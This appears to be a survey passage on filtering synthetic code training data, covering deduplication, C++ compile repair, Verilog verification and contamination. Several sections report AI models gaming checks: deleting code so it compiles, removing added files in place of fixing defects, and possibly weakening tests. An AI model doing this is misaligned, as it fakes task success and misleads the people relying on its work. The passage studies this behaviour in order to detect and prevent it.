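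The share s must be measured in the units being scored, which may not be files. At the split Allamanis used, about 24% of JavaScript-150k's test files would be near-copies. Even if JsNice had named every variable in those files correctly, its score would have risen only from 34.4% to about 50%, but it reached 55%. The copied files must therefore have contained at least 31% of the variables, probably because they were longer than average.

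### Files or whole repositories

Developers of code models now routinely deduplicate their training data, but they must choose between two methods. File-level deduplication compares individual files, while repository-level deduplication compares whole projects and removes those that closely resemble another. A file copied into two otherwise different projects therefore remains in both under the repository-level method. The argument for that method is that it keeps projects complete, so a model can learn from them how files refer to one another.

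The *OpenCoder* team tried both methods on 1,364 billion tokens of Python and trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters once through each result.

| Deduplication | Tokens kept | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| File level | 32.7 billion (2.4%) | 18.9 | 19.4 |
| Repository level | 99.5 billion (7.3%) | 17.0 | 13.6 |

The model trained on data deduplicated by file did better with a third of the tokens, and therefore about a third of the computation. The HumanEval difference is only about three of 164 tasks, but the MBPP difference is larger. After repository-level deduplication, 52% of the remaining tokens were in files identical to another file, and a further pass at file level would have removed 68%. Much of the extra training therefore repeated the same text.

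This benefit differs from the one in Allamanis's experiments. HumanEval and MBPP are separate benchmarks, not a random slice of the collection, so removing repeated files improved the model itself and not just the measurement. However, both benchmarks consist of short, self-contained functions. They don't test understanding of how a project's files fit together, which is the main thing repository-level deduplication protects.

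### Problem sets that overlap

Fine-tuning data often comes from several public datasets, which may have drawn on the same sources. For *EvolveCoder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) pooled 75,084 programming problems from five public datasets for reinforcement learning. They embedded each problem's description and, when two embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9, kept one of the two problems at random. This left 30,437 problems, or 41%.

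| Source | Before | After | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 26,433 | 13,776 | 52% |
| Codeforces | 10,024 | 4,959 | 49% |
| CodeContests | 13,610 | 4,386 | 32% |
| SYNTHETIC-1 (PrimeIntellect) | 16,252 | 5,021 | 31% |
| APPS | 8,765 | 2,295 | 26% |

Ruan and colleagues give the range as 31% to 52%, but their own counts for APPS put the lower end at 26%. APPS overlaps heavily with TACO, and when a problem appeared in both, one copy was removed at random, so a low figure does not mean that a dataset repeats its own problems. A developer who combined the five datasets without removing duplicates would have given the most widely republished problems several times the weight of the others.

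The team also reports that the average similarity of a problem to its ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.792 to 0.698. This is weak evidence that the filter worked well, since deleting close neighbours is bound to lower that average. The model they trained on the final dataset improved by an average of 4.2 points on four benchmarks, but they had also rewritten the problems and strengthened the tests, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from deduplication.

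### Repetition without copying

Generated datasets can be just as repetitive, even without copied files. One reason is a shortage of seeds. Code Alpaca, for example, has about 950 instructions per seed. Another is that a single teacher model usually generates the whole dataset, and it repeats the same ideas, names and solutions. The teacher's training data also includes textbooks and tutorials that repeat the same exercises, such as reversing a string or testing whether a number is prime, so a general request for an exercise tends to produce one of these.

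Chance alone causes a lot of repetition. Suppose a teacher knows N exercises and picks one at random M times. The expected number of different exercises is

N × [1 − (1 − 1/N)^M]

With N = 10,000 and M = 20,000, this comes to about 8,650 distinct exercises, so more than half of the dataset repeats an earlier exercise. Generating another 20,000 adds only about 1,170 new ones. Real teacher models produce fewer distinct exercises than this because they generate some exercises much more often than others.

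Developers therefore try to vary what the teacher sees. For one dataset, *OpenCoder* took seeds from a large collection of web pages and varied the programming language, difficulty and type of task in each request. For another, it gave the teacher documentation for particular software libraries. Ruan and colleagues used eight models to write candidate solutions, because one model would have produced a narrower range of mistakes.

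A filter designed for copied files will miss much of the remaining repetition. It does not detect semantic duplicates, and Allamanis's rule would skip many generated exercises because they are so short.

### The cost of removing too much

A stricter filter also removes useful examples. JsNice's accuracy on test files without duplicates fell from 34.4% to 29.4% when it trained on deduplicated data, and Allamanis suggests that losing so many examples hurt it more than the duplicates had. He adds that small variations on the same code may make a model more robust.

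A filter that compares problem descriptions can mistake different problems for duplicates. Contest sites sometimes publish an easy and a hard version of a problem, with nearly identical descriptions that differ mainly in the size of the input. The simple method that solves the easy version may be far too slow for the hard one. A filter that compares solutions can also treat the recursive gcd function and the loop as duplicates, so the model may learn only one of the two methods.

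Other filters can narrow a dataset in the same way. *OpenCoder* reports that when its training code was limited to projects with at least five GitHub stars, a measure of popularity, the model scored lower on HumanEval. Its training loss, which measures how badly it predicts its training data, was also lower, normally a good sign. The paper's explanation is that the remaining code was less varied and therefore easier to predict.

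Allamanis proposes keeping duplicates but giving them less weight. Each file in a group of c near-copies gets a weight of 1/c in training, so the group counts as one example and the model still trains on every variant. Developers still have to remove any copies of test items.

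## C++ repairs that compile by deleting the code

When a program does not compile, the easiest way to make it compile is often to delete the part that the compiler objects to. This C++ function should return the average of a list of numbers:

```cpp
#include <vector>

double average(const std::vector<double>& values) {
    double total = 0;
    for (double v : values) total += v;
    return total / count;
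}
```

The compiler rejects the function because `count` is undefined. The right repair replaces `count` with `values.size()`. Deleting `/ count` also makes the code compile, but the function then returns the sum instead of the mean, so the list [2, 4, 6] gives 12 instead of 4. Deleting the whole last line works too, because GCC, a widely used C++ compiler, only warns when a function declared to return a value doesn't return one. The most drastic repair is to replace everything with `int main() {}`, a complete program that does nothing and compiles whatever the original error was.

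Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *CCrepairBench*, trained small models to repair C++ programs and measured how often the models deleted code to make a program compile when they were rewarded only for compiling.

### Programs written to fail

Most synthetic code datasets discard programs that don't compile, but Sun and colleagues needed programs that fail to compile, each for a known reason. They started by copying the explanation and any sample code for each error in Microsoft's online list of C++ compiler errors. Many samples were fragments, so they used a language model to add the code needed to make each one a complete file.

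This gave too few examples, so the team had the model Qwen3-32B write new ones. For each type of error:

1. The model wrote varied C++ programs meant to trigger that error.
2. The team compiled each program and recorded the compiler's actual message.
3. The same model compared the message with the description of the intended error, and the team kept the program only if the two matched.

The third step is necessary because a program can fail for the wrong reason. A model asked for a type mismatch may also omit a semicolon, and the compiler may then report only the missing semicolon. The same model wrote and checked the examples, but the check is fairly easy because it only requires comparing an error message with a description. The team then removed errors specific to Microsoft's compiler and inspected a random sample of the remaining data by hand.

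The paper describes no comparison between training and test programs. One model wrote most of the programs in each set from the same list of errors, so near-copies of test programs in the training data may have raised the trained models' scores somewhat.

### Training with and without a reward for genuine fixes

The main experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model wrote eight repairs for each faulty program, and training made the repairs with above-average rewards more likely.

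An LLM judge sorted every repair into one of four classes. A genuine fix corrects the error and keeps the program's original behaviour. A trivial deletion removes the offending code. An excessive modification changes more than the error requires, and an invalid fix leaves the error in place or adds a new one. The reward was

R = S_judge + S_compile

where

- S_judge = 0.5 if the judge calls the repair a genuine fix, and 0 otherwise;
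- S_compile = 0.5 if S_judge is above 0 and the program compiles, and 0 otherwise.

A deletion therefore received no reward, even if it compiled. The team also varied how much of the maximum reward of 1 was for a genuine fix. The table shows the percentage of repairs that compiled and the percentage that the judge considered genuine.

| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Compiled | Genuine |
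|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 49.9 |
| Fine-tuning on about 14,000 repairs by Qwen3-32B | 75.2 | 62.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, genuine fix worth 0.5 (the full method) | 81.9 | 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, genuine fix worth 0.9 | 81.1 | 69.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, genuine fix worth 0.1 | 33.5 | 27.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, genuine fix worth 0 | 97.0 | 0.9 |

With the full method, the small model performed about as well as an untrained model with 14 billion parameters. When genuine fixes earned no reward, almost every repair compiled, but 96% of those that compiled were trivial deletions. These deletions made up about 93% of all repairs, and almost no repair was genuine. Judged by compile rate alone, the resulting model would have ranked first of the six.

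The published formula can't describe that last run exactly. If S_judge is always 0, S_compile is always 0 and the model has nothing to learn from, so the team must have rewarded any program that compiled. The run with a value of 0.1 is also puzzling, because it left the model worse on both measures than before training. The paper doesn't explain this, so the results don't show how large the reward for a genuine fix has to be.

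### How far to trust the judge

The percentages of genuine fixes depend on the judge, which Sun and colleagues compared with five human experts on 100 repairs. Measured against the experts' most common answer for each repair, the judge had an F1 score of 0.602. The experts scored 0.592 against one another, and random answers would score about 0.25.

The team concludes that the judge is about as reliable as a human expert, but the two scores are not quite comparable. The judge's score measures agreement with the experts' most common answer, in which individual mistakes partly cancel out, while the experts' score measures their agreement with one another. Both scores are modest, which means that the experts often disagreed about what counts as a genuine fix. The judge's ratings can support a contrast as large as 70.8% against 0.9%, but a difference of one or two percentage points means little.

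The same judge supplied both the reward and the final score, so the full method's 70.8% may include repairs that merely resemble what the judge accepts. This doesn't affect the run that learned to delete code, because its reward didn't use the judge.

### From a reward to a filter

This experiment used the compiler as a training reward, while most developers of synthetic datasets use it as a filter. A compile-only filter would accept every one of those deletions, but it would not train the model to produce them, because the model does not learn from the filter's results. The number of deletions that reach the dataset depends on how often the model already writes them.

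Some of the compiling repairs from untrained models in the same study were also not genuine: at least 22% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, at least 8% for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and at least 11% for Qwen3-32B, which wrote the fine-tuning data in the table. These figures are minimums because the judge may have called some repairs genuine that did not compile. Filtering Qwen3-32B's repairs only by whether they compile would therefore leave at least one faulty example in nine. That is a real flaw in a training set, but far below the 99% in the run that rewarded only compiling.

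A compiler filter raises the share of deletions somewhat, because deletions compile more reliably than genuine attempts at a repair. Suppose 5% of a model's repairs are deletions, all of which compile, and 60% of the others compile. Out of 100 repairs, the filter keeps 5 deletions and 57 others, so the share of deletions rises from 5% to about 8%.

The difference between a filter and a reward shrinks if a developer trains the model on the surviving repairs, has it write new ones and filters again. If deletions start as a share d of the repairs, a share p of the other repairs compiles, and the model reproduces the mix it was trained on, then after k rounds

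deletions / other repairs = [d / (1 − d)] × (1/p)^k

With the numbers above, deletions make up 13% of the survivors after two rounds, 40% after five and 90% after ten. In practice, the model would probably also get better at genuine repairs, which would raise p and slow the rise in deletions.

*Break-It-Fix-It* (Yasunaga and Liang, 2021) used such a loop. A model proposed repairs to faulty programs, a parser or compiler accepted or rejected them, and the accepted repairs became training data for the next round. On short Python programs, two rounds raised the share of successful repairs from 62.0% to 90.5%. Yasunaga and Liang could not automatically check whether a repair preserved a program's meaning, so for Python they accepted only repairs that changed fewer than five tokens. A limit like this rules out replacing a long function with an empty one, but not deleting `/ count`, which removes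 only two tokens.

### Repairs by stronger models

Larger models also write repairs that compile but are wrong, often without deleting anything. *ComBench* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) collected 200 real compile errors from four large C and C++ projects and asked models from 2025 to repair them, without training the models further. GPT-5's repairs compiled in 146 cases, but human reviewers found that only 82 of those did what the projects' developers had intended. A compile-only filter would have kept all 146, of which 44% were wrong.

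In one example from OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet connections, the code used an error constant that did not exist. A nearby comment suggested that the other side's key was probably weak. GPT-5 replaced the constant with a general "internal error" constant that did exist. The program compiled but would have sent the other computer a misleading alert. A filter that checked only for missing code would not catch this.

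The reviewers' standard was strict. They also rejected a repair to Bitcoin's software that used the standard version of a component instead of the project's own, partly because it could break the program under other build settings. This strictness may help explain why the share of wrong repairs is so much higher than in *CCrepairBench*, whose programs are also much smaller.

Deletion is still common among newer models. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted defects in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects and asked coding agents to review and correct each change in five runs. The defects broke project rules, such as a ban on printing messages from certain parts of the code, and most were not compile errors. The largest model, Claude Fable 5.1, repaired the change in 56 of 125 runs. In another 44, it got rid of the defect by removing new work, usually by deleting or emptying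 a file the change had added. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 did this in 31 runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 13.

Wynter also had the agents work with a commercial checker that reported each violation and warned them when an added file disappeared. Fable removed new work in 17 runs with the deletion warning off and in none with it on. The number fell from 29 to 2 for Sonnet and from 19 to 7 for Haiku. Wynter's company sells the checker, but the deletion warning needs only a list of the files before and after, which any developer could produce.

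A compile check is still needed alongside the deletion warning. With the checker's help, Haiku produced 107 repairs that removed the defect and kept the added files, but only 86 of them also compiled and kept the feature working.

A filter can't simply reject every deletion, because some are correct. In *PhantomRun*, Fu, Ermedahl and colleagues (2026) used models to repair failed builds of software for embedded devices. They mention that models sometimes delete large amounts of code just to get past the build. In one case, however, deleting 46 files was correct because the project's own notes said that the code for an old processor could be removed. Li and colleagues used the simpler rule for their benchmark and excluded any human repair that deleted the file with the error.

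### Running the code and describing it

The execution filter in *PrivCode++* removed 17,190 of 50,000 generated programs (34.38%) because they failed to compile or crashed. This rate is probably higher than usual because *PrivCode++* added noise while training the small model that wrote the programs. The noise was meant to let the model imitate private code without revealing it, but such noise tends to make a model's code worse.

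The paper describes no tests in this filter, so the filter would catch few deletions. The `average` function without `/ count` still runs and returns a number, and an empty program runs without crashing.

The second filter, called a round-trip check, compares a model's description of each program with the program's instruction. It removed another 2,955 programs, or 5.91% of the original 50,000 and 9% of those that had passed the first filter. The team also tried two variants of the method, one that trained the component that steers each program's content on public code only, and one that left that component out.

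| Version | Removed by running | Removed by round-trip check | Round-trip removals as a share of programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PrivCode++* | 34.38% | 5.91% | 9% |
| Steering component trained on public code | 57.18% | 18.46% | 43% |
| No steering component | 93.63% | 2.19% | 34% |

The paper states that the full method lost fewer programs than either variant at each filter. The raw percentages contradict this in the last row, where the round-trip check removed only 2.19% of that variant's programs. But few of those programs ran, and the check rejected a third of the ones that did, so the last column supports the paper's conclusion.

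A round-trip check could catch a deletion if the instruction was written before the program. A model describing the shortened `average` function should say that it returns a sum, which doesn't match a request for an average, although the model might rely on the function's name and describe an average instead. In *PrivCode++*, the program came first, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote the instruction by summarising it. If the function returned a sum, the instruction could also ask for a sum, and the pair would be correct.

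The same Llama model also did the round-trip check. If it misread a program the same way both times, the instruction and the description would agree and the faulty pair would stay in the dataset. When the team used an 8-billion-parameter Llama for the check instead of the 70-billion-parameter one, the final model's HumanEval score fell from 68.3 to 64.0. The difference is only about seven problems, but it suggests that the choice of checking model matters.

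## Hardware design code checked by syntax, simulation and equivalence

The round-trip check in *PrivCode++* used a language model to judge whether two descriptions matched. For small electronic circuits, a tool can often prove whether two designs are equivalent, so circuit designs are useful for studying what each stronger check adds to a training set.

Verilog is a language for describing digital circuits. Its statements describe parts that work at the same time, unlike the steps of a Python program. A program called a synthesis tool translates the description into logic gates.

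Public Verilog is scarce, which *VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee and colleagues, 2026) attributes to companies keeping most of their designs secret. One large open code collection has 1.91 million items of Verilog and 80.6 million of Python, according to *CodeV* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Early models therefore wrote Verilog poorly. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4 solved 88.4% of the Python problems in HumanEval but only 43.5% of the hand-written problems in VerilogEval, the most common Verilog benchmark. Researchers responded by generating data. *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 102 papers and found 34 training datasets.

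### From public code to training pairs

RTLCoder, an early dataset, has about 27,000 pairs of instructions and code. GPT-3.5 wrote both, and the team kept the pairs that passed a syntax check. Zhao and colleagues instead built a five-step pipeline that collects real code and has GPT-3.5 describe it. They checked descriptions by hand and found 64.7% accurate, whereas GPT-3.5 solved only 33.5% of Verilog problems.

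1. **Collect.** The team downloaded over 1.5 million modules, the building blocks of a Verilog design, from GitHub. They dropped files that referred to other files or were longer than 4,096 characters.
2. **Deduplicate.** They went through the files in order and dropped any with a Jaccard similarity above 0.8 to an earlier one, using MinHash signatures of 128 numbers.
3. **Check syntax.** They compiled each file with Icarus Verilog, a free simulator, and dropped the failures.
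4. **Describe.** GPT-3.5 wrote a detailed description of each module and then a shorter summary to serve as the instruction.
5. **Decontaminate.** They removed examples whose code had a ROUGE-L above 0.5 with any benchmark solution, a cut-off they took from RTLCoder.

About 165,000 examples remained. No step tests whether each description matches its code, and judging by the hand check, about a third may not.

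The team also compared the two approaches using 27,000 examples each and the same base model. On the 143 VerilogEval problems with descriptions written by a GPT model, the model trained on real code solved 72.3% with one attempt, against 59.8% for plain fine-tuning on RTLCoder. On the 156 hand-written problems, both solved 39.1% with one attempt. Familiarity with GPT's way of describing code may explain part of the lead on the GPT-described problems, but it can't explain all of it, because the model trained on real code also led on the hand-written problems with ten attempts (58.3% against 51.3%).

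### ROUGE-L on a small circuit

A half adder adds two one-bit numbers and returns a sum and a carry:

```verilog
module half_adder(input a, input b, output sum, output cout);
  assign sum = a ^ b;
  assign cout = a & b;
endmodule
```

The symbol `^` gives 1 if the inputs differ, and `&` gives 1 if both are 1. Suppose a benchmark contains this module and the training data contains two others. One is the same circuit with its two assignments replaced by `assign {cout, sum} = a + b;`. The other is a half subtractor with outputs `diff` and `borrow`, where `borrow` is `~a & b`.

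With tokens counted as for the gcd functions, the rewritten half adder has a ROUGE-L of 0.78 with the benchmark's version, and the half subtractor has 0.83. The subtractor scores higher than the copy even though it is a different circuit, because most tokens in such short modules are shared keywords and punctuation. A cut-off of 0.5 removes both modules, while a cut-off of 0.8 removes the subtractor and keeps the copy.

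*VeriLadder* (Rajabi, Yang and Patnaik, 2026) filters existing datasets with both cut-offs, 0.5 between instructions and 0.8 between programs. The instruction comparison could still catch the rewritten half adder if its instruction resembled the benchmark's.

### A filter that counts modules

In *ITERTL*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2024) report a large gain from filtering. They fine-tuned a 16-billion-parameter model on 10,000 RTLCoder instructions, for which GPT-4o had written new code. In the iterative version, the model also spent several rounds writing multiple answers to each instruction and learning to prefer those with higher scores. The table shows pass@1 on the hand-written VerilogEval problems.

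| | One round of training | Iterative training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 42.9% | 51.9% |
| With the filter | 51.9% | 53.8% |

The filter tests only whether the code contains more than one module, though the paper describes it as encouraging high-quality, self-contained code. It discards reference answers with multiple modules and gives the model's own multi-module answers the lowest possible score. Every other answer that passes a syntax check gets the highest score, regardless of what the circuit computes.

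The filter helped because the unfiltered data had taught the model to use modules without defining them. When asked for a 4-bit adder, for example, it used a smaller module that it never wrote. A synthesis tool would report the missing module, much as a linker reports a missing function in C. But many designs with several modules are complete and correct, and one benchmark's own solution for an 8-bit adder has two. Some of the gain may therefore come from matching the short, single-module format of VerilogEval.

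With one answer to each of 156 problems, the gain from 42.9% to 51.9% is 14 more correct answers, and the gain from 51.9% to 53.8% is three more. The first gain is hard to attribute to chance. Neither gain measures the effect of removing incorrect code.

### Code that parses but makes no circuit

Rajabi and colleagues ran the open-source synthesis tool Yosys on RTLCoder and on PyraNet, a collection of about 690,000 designs. Both datasets had been checked for syntax, but 28% of the RTLCoder designs and 43% of the PyraNet designs failed synthesis, typically because of missing modules, mismatched widths or code that works only in a simulator. PyraNet also includes a language model's quality rating for each design, but the ratings were almost unrelated to whether the designs could be synthesised (rank correlation 0.08).

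Another 11.8% of the RTLCoder designs passed synthesis but produced no gates. Some were correct, such as a module that only joins wires. Others were wrong, including a module that should have been an AND gate but returned 1 for every input, so Yosys removed its logic as unnecessary. A check that only recorded whether synthesis succeeded would have accepted this module.

Synthesis also doesn't check whether a working circuit matches the instruction, so a model can learn to produce the wrong circuit from valid code. In one RTLCoder pair, the instruction describes a circuit with four inputs that detects multiples of 3, but the code counts how many inputs are 1 and tests whether that count is divisible by 3. The input 1100 is the number 12, a multiple of 3, but it contains two ones, so the code returns 0.

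### Simulation with generated tests

Simulation can catch such errors by running the design against a testbench, the circuit equivalent of a set of software tests. Wu and colleagues observed an error that a weak testbench would miss. A model's half adder used OR instead of AND for the carry:

| a | b | Correct carry | Carry with OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
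| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This version passes a syntax check and synthesis. A testbench that tried only the first and last rows would accept it too.

*VeriCoder* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2025) added a simulation check to OriGen, a dataset of 217,462 model-written designs that had passed only a syntax check. GPT-4o-mini wrote a test for each design. If the design failed its test, the model was given the error message and revised the design, the test or both, for up to five attempts in total. This left 125,777 examples, 58% of the original dataset.

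The main example is a module that should return 1 only if all three of its inputs are 1. The original code compiled, but one block kept triggering itself, so the simulation never finished. GPT-4o-mini repaired it, but the test checks only the case where all three inputs are 1, so an OR gate would also have passed. Allowing the model to change the test adds another risk, because the model can make a failing design pass by weakening the test.

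The team fine-tuned the same model on equal amounts of original and validated data. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within five attempts on VerilogEval and on RTLLM, a benchmark of 29 design problems.

| Training data | VerilogEval | RTLLM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 41.4 |
| Original OriGen | 53.5 | 44.8 |
| Validated | 55.8 | 48.3 |

Validation added 2.3 points on VerilogEval. On RTLLM, each step in the table is a difference of only one problem. The untrained model scores 44.8% on RTLLM elsewhere in the same paper, so results can vary by that much without any training. The validated data also contains code that GPT-4o-mini rewrote, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better code from that of removing failures.

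Wei and colleagues also generated tests for 1,000 designs from RTLCoder, and only 24.4% of the designs passed. Faulty tests may have caused some of these failures. *VeriReason* (2025) describes stricter checks on RTLCoder, in which GPT-4.1 checked the code against the instruction and each testbench had at least 100 cases.

### Random inputs against a reference design

Developers who start from real code don't have to write expected outputs, because the original design supplies them. In *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had one model describe about 150,000 pieces of Verilog from GitHub and another, DeepSeek-R1, write new code from each description. They fed the same random inputs to the old and new designs and compared the outputs. A match suggests the description was good enough to rebuild the circuit.

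For a circuit without memory, the team tried 100,000 random inputs. If an error affects only one value of a 16-bit input, these tests have a 78% chance of catching it. With a 32-bit input, the chance is about 1 in 43,000. For circuits with memory, the team asked a model to insert subtle errors into correct designs. Random tests found 65% of these errors, while tests written by a language model found 40%. The random tests also rejected fewer correct designs (0.3% against 7.6%).

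The team applied this check only to the 3,100 examples for reinforcement learning, which had to match the original design. Before that stage, they fine-tuned on 87,000 examples, after removing easy problems, originals that failed synthesis and code whose ROUGE-L similarity to a benchmark was above 0.5. Reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 from 57.4% to 72.9% on RTLLM and from 65.7% to 69.9% on the hand-written VerilogEval problems.

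To measure the effect of the matching requirement, Zhu and colleagues also trained a model on about 14,000 problems that used DeepSeek-R1's unchecked code as the reference. This model earned lower rewards throughout training, but that is only weak evidence that the check improves the final model. A wrong reference lowers the reward even for a correct answer, and the checked set contains only problems that DeepSeek-R1 had solved, which are probably easier.

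### Proof of equivalence

Logical equivalence checking replaces the random inputs with a search for any input on which two circuits differ. The tool connects both circuits to the same inputs and combines each pair of outputs with `^`, which gives 1 if they disagree. A program called a SAT solver then looks for an input that produces a 1 anywhere. For the two versions of the half adder's carry, the combined formula is

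(a & b) ^ (a | b) = a ^ b

This is 1 whenever the inputs differ, so the solver can return a = 0 and b = 1 as a counterexample. If no input gives a 1, the circuits are equivalent.

*VeriThoughts* (Yubeaton, Nakkab and colleagues, 2025) used equivalence checks to build a dataset of about 20,000 examples. Gemini wrote a question for each original design, DeepSeek-R1 answered it with reasoning and new code, and Yosys checked whether the new code was equivalent to the original. The team kept the pairs that failed and labelled them as mismatched.

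The check is complete for circuits without memory. For circuits with memory, the team's script searches only 50 time steps from a starting state of all zeros. A counter that should return to zero after 100 counts but does so after 200 would pass, because it matches the correct counter throughout those 50 steps.

A human expert reviewed 50 matched and 50 mismatched examples and found no errors in the matched ones, though with a sample of 50 the true error rate could be as high as about 6%. Among the mismatched examples, the question misdescribed the original code in 33, the new code failed to follow the question in 8, and both errors occurred in 9. The new code therefore answered the question correctly in two-thirds of the mismatches, so discarding every mismatch would have thrown away many usable pairs.

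The training experiments support the same conclusion. Yubeaton and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on sets of about 10,000 examples, with and without DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The table shows pass@1 in percent on their benchmark of 291 questions held out from the dataset and on the hand-written VerilogEval problems.

| Training examples | Own benchmark, with reasoning | Own benchmark, without | VerilogEval, with reasoning | VerilogEval, without |
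|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, original code | 75.5 | 49.0 | 34.6 | 21.9 |
| Mismatched, original code | 51.0 | 44.9 | 37.2 | 19.8 |
| Mismatched, new code | 82.8 | 51.0 | 37.3 | 37.9 |

When the original code was the target, a mismatch between it and the new code lowered the score on the team's benchmark by 24.5 points if the training examples included reasoning, but by only 4.1 if they didn't. A likely reason is that the reasoning led to the new code, so pairing it with a different original taught the model to reason towards one circuit and write another. Using the new code as the target removed this conflict and gave better results than the matched examples on both benchmarks.

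The comparison is confounded because the mismatched designs were longer (typically around 50 lines instead of 24) and more of them had memory. The model may have learned more from them simply because they were harder. The VerilogEval scores with reasoning may also be too low, because the team limited those answers to 1,024 tokens, compared with 16,384 on its own benchmark.

The models' scores on the team's benchmark are high partly because its questions came from the same pipeline as the training data. Collini and colleagues later tested 18 models on this benchmark and VerilogEval. The models trained on this dataset were among the best open models on the team's benchmark but did less well on VerilogEval. They were also sensitive to the wording of prompts. When the prompt asked for a structured answer or a rewritten specification first, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@10 on the team's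 benchmark fell by 17 to 39 points.

Rajabi and colleagues use equivalence checking to repair instructions instead of discarding them. One model rewrites the instruction, and a model from another company builds a circuit from the new text alone. If this circuit differs from the original one, the first model receives the counterexample and tries again. This raised the share of RTLCoder designs that the second model could rebuild from 26.1% to 78.2%. The first figure is low partly because many instructions leave out the names of inputs and outputs, which the equivalence check needs. But in the example about multiples of 3, supplying the names didn't help, because all five attempts still treated the four inputs as one number.

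### Inferring contamination from a model's answers

None of these checks shows whether a model has already seen the benchmark. Developers often can't search a model's initial training data for copies, because companies rarely publish it. *VeriContaminated* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) therefore used two methods from earlier research to look for signs of memorisation in the answers of 12 models.

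The first method, CDD, has a model answer the same problem 50 times and counts how many tokens differ between the answers. If the answers are nearly identical, it marks the problem as contaminated. The second, Min-K% Prob, examines the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, here the bottom 20%. An unfamiliar text should contain some surprising tokens, so the method marks a problem as contaminated if even these are fairly probable.

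The table shows the share of VerilogEval problems that each method marked, and the share that the model solved.

| Model | CDD | Min-K% Prob | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99% | 97% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 27% | 10% | 20% |
| Llama 2 | 18% | 68% | 4% |
| GPT-2 | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the strong results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The figures could equally come from a capable model answering easy problems confidently, since there are few natural ways to write a half adder. The two methods also disagree. For Llama 2, which solved none of the RTLLM problems, Min-K% Prob marked 84% of them as contaminated, while CDD marked 24%.

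In one of the paper's examples, a model fine-tuned on Verilog wrote a shift register, which moves stored bits along by one place, using the same expression as the benchmark's solution. The paper treats this as memorisation, but the expression is a standard way to write a shift register, so the model could have learned it from other designs.

The team then tested a remedy called TED, which leaves the training data unchanged but removes duplicate answers and those that look most like memorised output before scoring. To simulate contamination, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on RTLCoder and on VeriGen, a collection of public Verilog. Pass rates fell as TED removed more answers, which the paper presents as a trade-off between fairness and code quality. TED can't distinguish a memorised answer from one the model gives consistently because it is right, so some of the lost points may reflect real skill.

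Searching the training data gives stronger evidence because it produces specific pairs of programs that someone can inspect. Wang and colleagues compared the syntax tree of each benchmark solution with those of the designs in the two fine-tuning datasets, and found close matches in both, especially RTLCoder. RTLCoder had used the ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.5, but a tree comparison can match designs whose names differ. Small circuits can also have similar trees by coincidence (the half adder and half subtractor have nearly the same one), so a reviewer would have to read the matched pairs to know how many are copies.

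## Languages with little public code

Verilog is one of many languages in which models have had little code to learn from. The Stack, a public code collection, holds 64 gigabytes of Python but only about 1 gigabyte of OCaml and half a gigabyte of Scheme and Racket, according to Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs*. Generating more training data is difficult because a model trained on little code in a language also writes it badly. When the team showed StarCoderBase, a 15-billion-parameter model, five Racket functions and had it write five more, four of the new ones had bugs. The checks therefore have to reject more of the generated code in these languages than in Python.

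### Translating tested Python functions

Cassano and colleagues got around the problem by starting from Python, which the model knew well. Their method, MultiPL-T, has four steps.

1. **Select.** From 22.3 million Python functions in the Stack, the team kept 432,361 that had a description, passed a type checker and showed no sign of being unfinished.
2. **Test.** A model wrote tests for each function. The team discarded tests that the function failed, then discarded functions whose remaining tests ran less than 90% of their lines. This left about 133,000.
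3. **Translate.** StarCoderBase wrote 50 translations of each function, or 100 for OCaml.
4. **Check.** A conventional rule-based program translated the tests, and the team kept every translation that passed all of them.

The rule-based translator can't repeat the model's misinterpretations, because it either converts a test such as `gcd(18, 12) == 6` exactly or reports that it can't. Without the fourth step, the method did not improve the larger model's score. The model scored 11.8 before training, 11.6 after fine-tuning on unchecked Racket translations, and 21.0 after fine-tuning on checked ones.

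The surviving translations included many near-copies. The team stripped out comments and removed one of any two programs whose ROUGE-L similarity was above 0.6. They first compared translations of the same function, then shuffled all the programs into random groups of 200 and compared them within each group, over several rounds. The shuffling is a weak way to find near-copies that came from different Python functions, because any given pair among 48,000 programs lands in the same group only about once in 240 rounds.

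For Lua, deduplication reduced 1.4 million functions to about 48,000. A 1-billion-parameter model scored 17.3 after training on the smaller set for under 30 minutes, and 17.1 after training on the full set for 12 hours. The team wanted to keep solutions that differ in form, such as a recursive version and a loop, but a ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.6 may be too strict to keep both when the functions are short. The two gcd functions compared earlier score 0.71, so the filter would remove one of them.

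The table shows pass@1 before and after fine-tuning on the translated functions.

| Language | StarCoderBase 15B | Code Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| OCaml | 6.9 → 19.9 | 23.2 → 29.3 |
| Racket | 11.8 → 21.0 | 21.9 → 33.1 |
| R | 10.2 → 17.3 | 23.0 → 28.5 |
| Julia | 21.1 → 35.2 | 41.9 → 44.5 |
| Lua | 26.6 → 31.0 | 41.7 → 44.9 |

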